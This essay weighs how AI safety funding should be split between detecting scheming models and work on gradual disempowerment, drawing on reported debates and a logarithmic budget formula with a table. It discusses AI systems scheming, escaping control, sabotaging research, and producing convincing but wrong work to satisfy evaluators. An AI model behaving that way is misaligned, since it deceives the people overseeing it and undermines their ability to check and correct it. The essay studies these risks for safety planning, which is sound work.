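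Greenblatt and Douglas also disagreed about whether to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. Douglas thought the period when people working with AI can do more than AI alone was particularly valuable, and wanted to lengthen it. He suggested tests that reward developers for models that work well with people, because it is easier to train a model to make users think it has done what they wanted than to train it to ask questions when it should. Greenblatt replied that making AI more useful to people would attract more investment in AI generally, so full automation might come just as soon. Neither had figures for the size of these effects. The tests would be worth having even if they didn't delay full automation, since a hospital could use them to choose which AI to buy.

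80,000 Hours is more cautious than either man. It considers gradual disempowerment potentially very important but is very uncertain about how likely it is and what would prevent it. It therefore wants more people to work on understanding the problem, but doesn't say how many. It also lists reasons to prioritize the problem less: advanced AI may help people solve it, systems that aren't scheming may be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, good solutions may not exist, and a future in which AI had most of the power might not be so bad.

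### An argument over 20%

In a 2025 exchange, John Wentworth and Buck Shlegeris, who had already disagreed about whether a dangerous AI would need to hide its plans, came closer to quantifying how research effort should be divided. They were debating research that aims to keep scheming models from doing serious damage, and Wentworth argued that most of the risk lies elsewhere. He was particularly worried that AI systems would produce convincing but wrong research on aligning superintelligence, and that people who couldn't tell it was wrong would rely on it. This could happen without the AI planning to mislead anyone, because training would have rewarded it for work its evaluators liked, and evaluators make predictable mistakes when work is hard to check.

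Shlegeris accepted that research on scheming models had limits, but found it very unconvincing that these limits justified giving it less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping such models from escaping or from sabotaging research on a massive scale would reduce the danger under a wide range of assumptions. He also said he hadn't justified a numerical estimate in any detail.

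Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement without ever arguing about it. Wentworth expects scheming by the first transformative AI systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. One reader worried that preventing small disasters would remove warnings that might make people more careful, but catching a model scheming could provide such a warning without a disaster.

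The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Someone could think that 70% of the risk doesn't involve scheming and still want to spend 30% of the money on scheming research. To reject a 20% minimum, Wentworth has to argue that scheming's share of the risk is much smaller than "less than half" suggests, or that research on scheming achieves much less per dollar than other safety research.

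### A formula for splitting the budget

In a simple model, a funder divides a fixed budget between detecting deception and all the work that would help against an AI that hides nothing, such as measuring outcomes and keeping staff in practice. Let *s* be the share of the risk that depends on the AI concealing something, and *x* the share of the budget spent on detection. Let *a* be the productivity of detection work and *b* that of the other work.

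The model also assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a line of work achieves the same additional amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, because researchers do the easiest useful projects first. Leaving out a constant that depends on the size of the budget, the total benefit is:

*s* × *a* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *s*) × *b* × ln(1 − *x*)

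At the best split, moving another dollar from one side to the other gains nothing. This happens when *sa*/*x* equals (1 − *s*)*b*/(1 − *x*), which rearranges to:

*x* = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If both kinds of work are equally productive, detection should get the same share of the budget as concealment has of the risk. A funder who moves from thinking that 80% of the risk needs concealment to thinking that 50% does should cut detection from 80% of the budget to 50%. If the other work is only half as productive, detection should get 67% even when the risk is evenly divided. The table gives detection's share for a wider range of views:

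| Share of risk that needs concealment | Other work half as productive as detection | Equally productive | Other work twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

In these terms, someone who thinks only 5% of the risk involves scheming could accept Shlegeris's 20% only if research on scheming were almost five times as productive as the alternatives. The comparison is loose because Shlegeris was talking about all safety research and about more than detectors.

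"Productive" here refers to how much of the relevant risk each doubling of the work removes. If following up patients costs half as much as training a probe, the same budget buys twice as much work but also uses up the easy projects sooner. Under logarithmic returns these effects cancel, so low cost alone doesn't justify giving outcome research a larger share of the budget.

The formula applies to the whole field's budget, so a single funder also has to consider what others already spend. Suppose the field spends $80 million on detection and $20 million on everything else, while the best split is even. The next dollar would then do four times as much good outside detection, so the next $60 million should all go there. This advice is consistent with believing that deception deserves half of the field's money.

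Being somewhat wrong about *s* wastes less of the budget than one might expect. If the risk is evenly divided and both kinds of work are equally productive, putting 80% into detection is equivalent to wasting 20% of the budget. Putting 98% into detection is equivalent to wasting almost three quarters of it. Experts' wide disagreement is therefore a good reason to avoid very lopsided budgets, but a weaker reason to spend years working out whether *s* is 0.5 or 0.6. A funder who can't decide between 0.8 and 0.4 can use the average, 0.6, because in this model the benefit of any given budget changes linearly with *s*.

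### Projects that help in both cases

The biggest fault in this model is that it assigns each project to only one category. Getting an AI system to report what it knows and keeping independent patient records would both help whether or not the system was hiding anything. Greenblatt's representatives also fit both categories. They would address a loss of power that nobody had hidden, but people would need some way to check them, because a representative secretly loyal to its manufacturer could be worse than none.

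The model can include a third line of work that helps against both kinds of risk. Even if this work is only half as productive against each as the specialised work, it should get a third of the budget, because it applies to all of the risk. That share is the same whether *s* is 0.8 or 0.5, and only the division of the other two thirds depends on *s*. People who disagree about scheming could therefore agree on a substantial part of the budget, provided such projects do help against both kinds of risk. Funders should ask for evidence that they do, since almost any applicant could claim it.

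### Researchers who can't change fields

Funding is much easier to move between research areas than people are. Suppose 80 researchers work on detection and 20 on everything else, and the best split would be even if everyone could switch without losing productivity. In that case, 30 people should move. If those who switched were only a third as productive in their new field, only ten should. An expert in reading a model's internal activity may know nothing about running a hospital trial, and retraining her could waste the expertise she already has.

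80,000 Hours suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology or political science may be well suited to studying gradual disempowerment, as well as people who know machine learning. Few historians would otherwise work on linear probes. To the extent that recruits come from outside machine learning, the two kinds of research compete for grants but hardly at all for staff. They also compete little for computing power, because a detector that reads the activity of a large model may need a lot of it, while a telephone survey of former patients needs almost none.

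### Which danger comes first

The formula also leaves out timing. If scheming could cause a disaster within three years and open delegation would take fifteen, a funder might reasonably put most of this year's money into detecting scheming and pay for work on delegation later, when AI could do much of it. Davidson's view that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait rests on a similar argument.

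Arriving later doesn't make a danger less important. Suppose people must get through two dangers and have a 70% chance of getting through each. Their overall chance is 49%. Raising either 70% to 80% raises the overall chance to 56%, whichever danger comes first, so the order affects only when the money has to be spent.

Some work on slow dangers can't wait. The hypothetical benefits office had to test its caseworkers before the AI arrived, because it could never collect a baseline once everyone depended on AI. A theory of how civilisations stay aligned with their members can wait, because it will be as useful in five years as it is today. Someone who expects scheming to come first could therefore postpone the theory but still fund the baselines now.

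### Neglected fields and other people's money

Logarithmic returns make the first dollars spent on a field extremely valuable, and every field gets some funding under the formula. That fits Douglas's claim that a student could make progress in 10 to 20 hours, but it is a worse description of experiments. A trial with four doctors would provide almost no evidence about deskilling, so a funder who could afford only that might do better to spend the money elsewhere. Returns on such projects are close to zero until the budget is large enough, and then rise quickly.

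Nobody knows how productive the neglected work would be, either. Suppose the risk is evenly divided, and work on open loss of control is either as productive as detection or only a fifth as productive. Detection should get 50% of the budget in the first case and 83% in the second. Learning which is right would change the budget by more than moving *s* from 0.5 to 0.8. This favours 80,000 Hours' recommendation to first pay some people to find out whether anything would help. Setting a date to review their findings would be worthwhile, since a field can spend a long time clarifying its problem.

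Douglas wants researchers to examine an objection that society will have its own reasons to prevent gradual disempowerment, so work on it needs less help from safety funders. Hospitals and insurers already have some reason to find out whether discharged patients die, and AI companies have a reason to pay for lie detectors because customers don't want a product that lies to them. In both cases, the incentive is weakest where an accurate result would be unwelcome. A hospital judged on throughput may not want to know what happens to its long-stay patients, and an AI company about to release a model may not want to know that the model is scheming. A safety funder could do the most good by paying people outside the hospital or company to run those tests.
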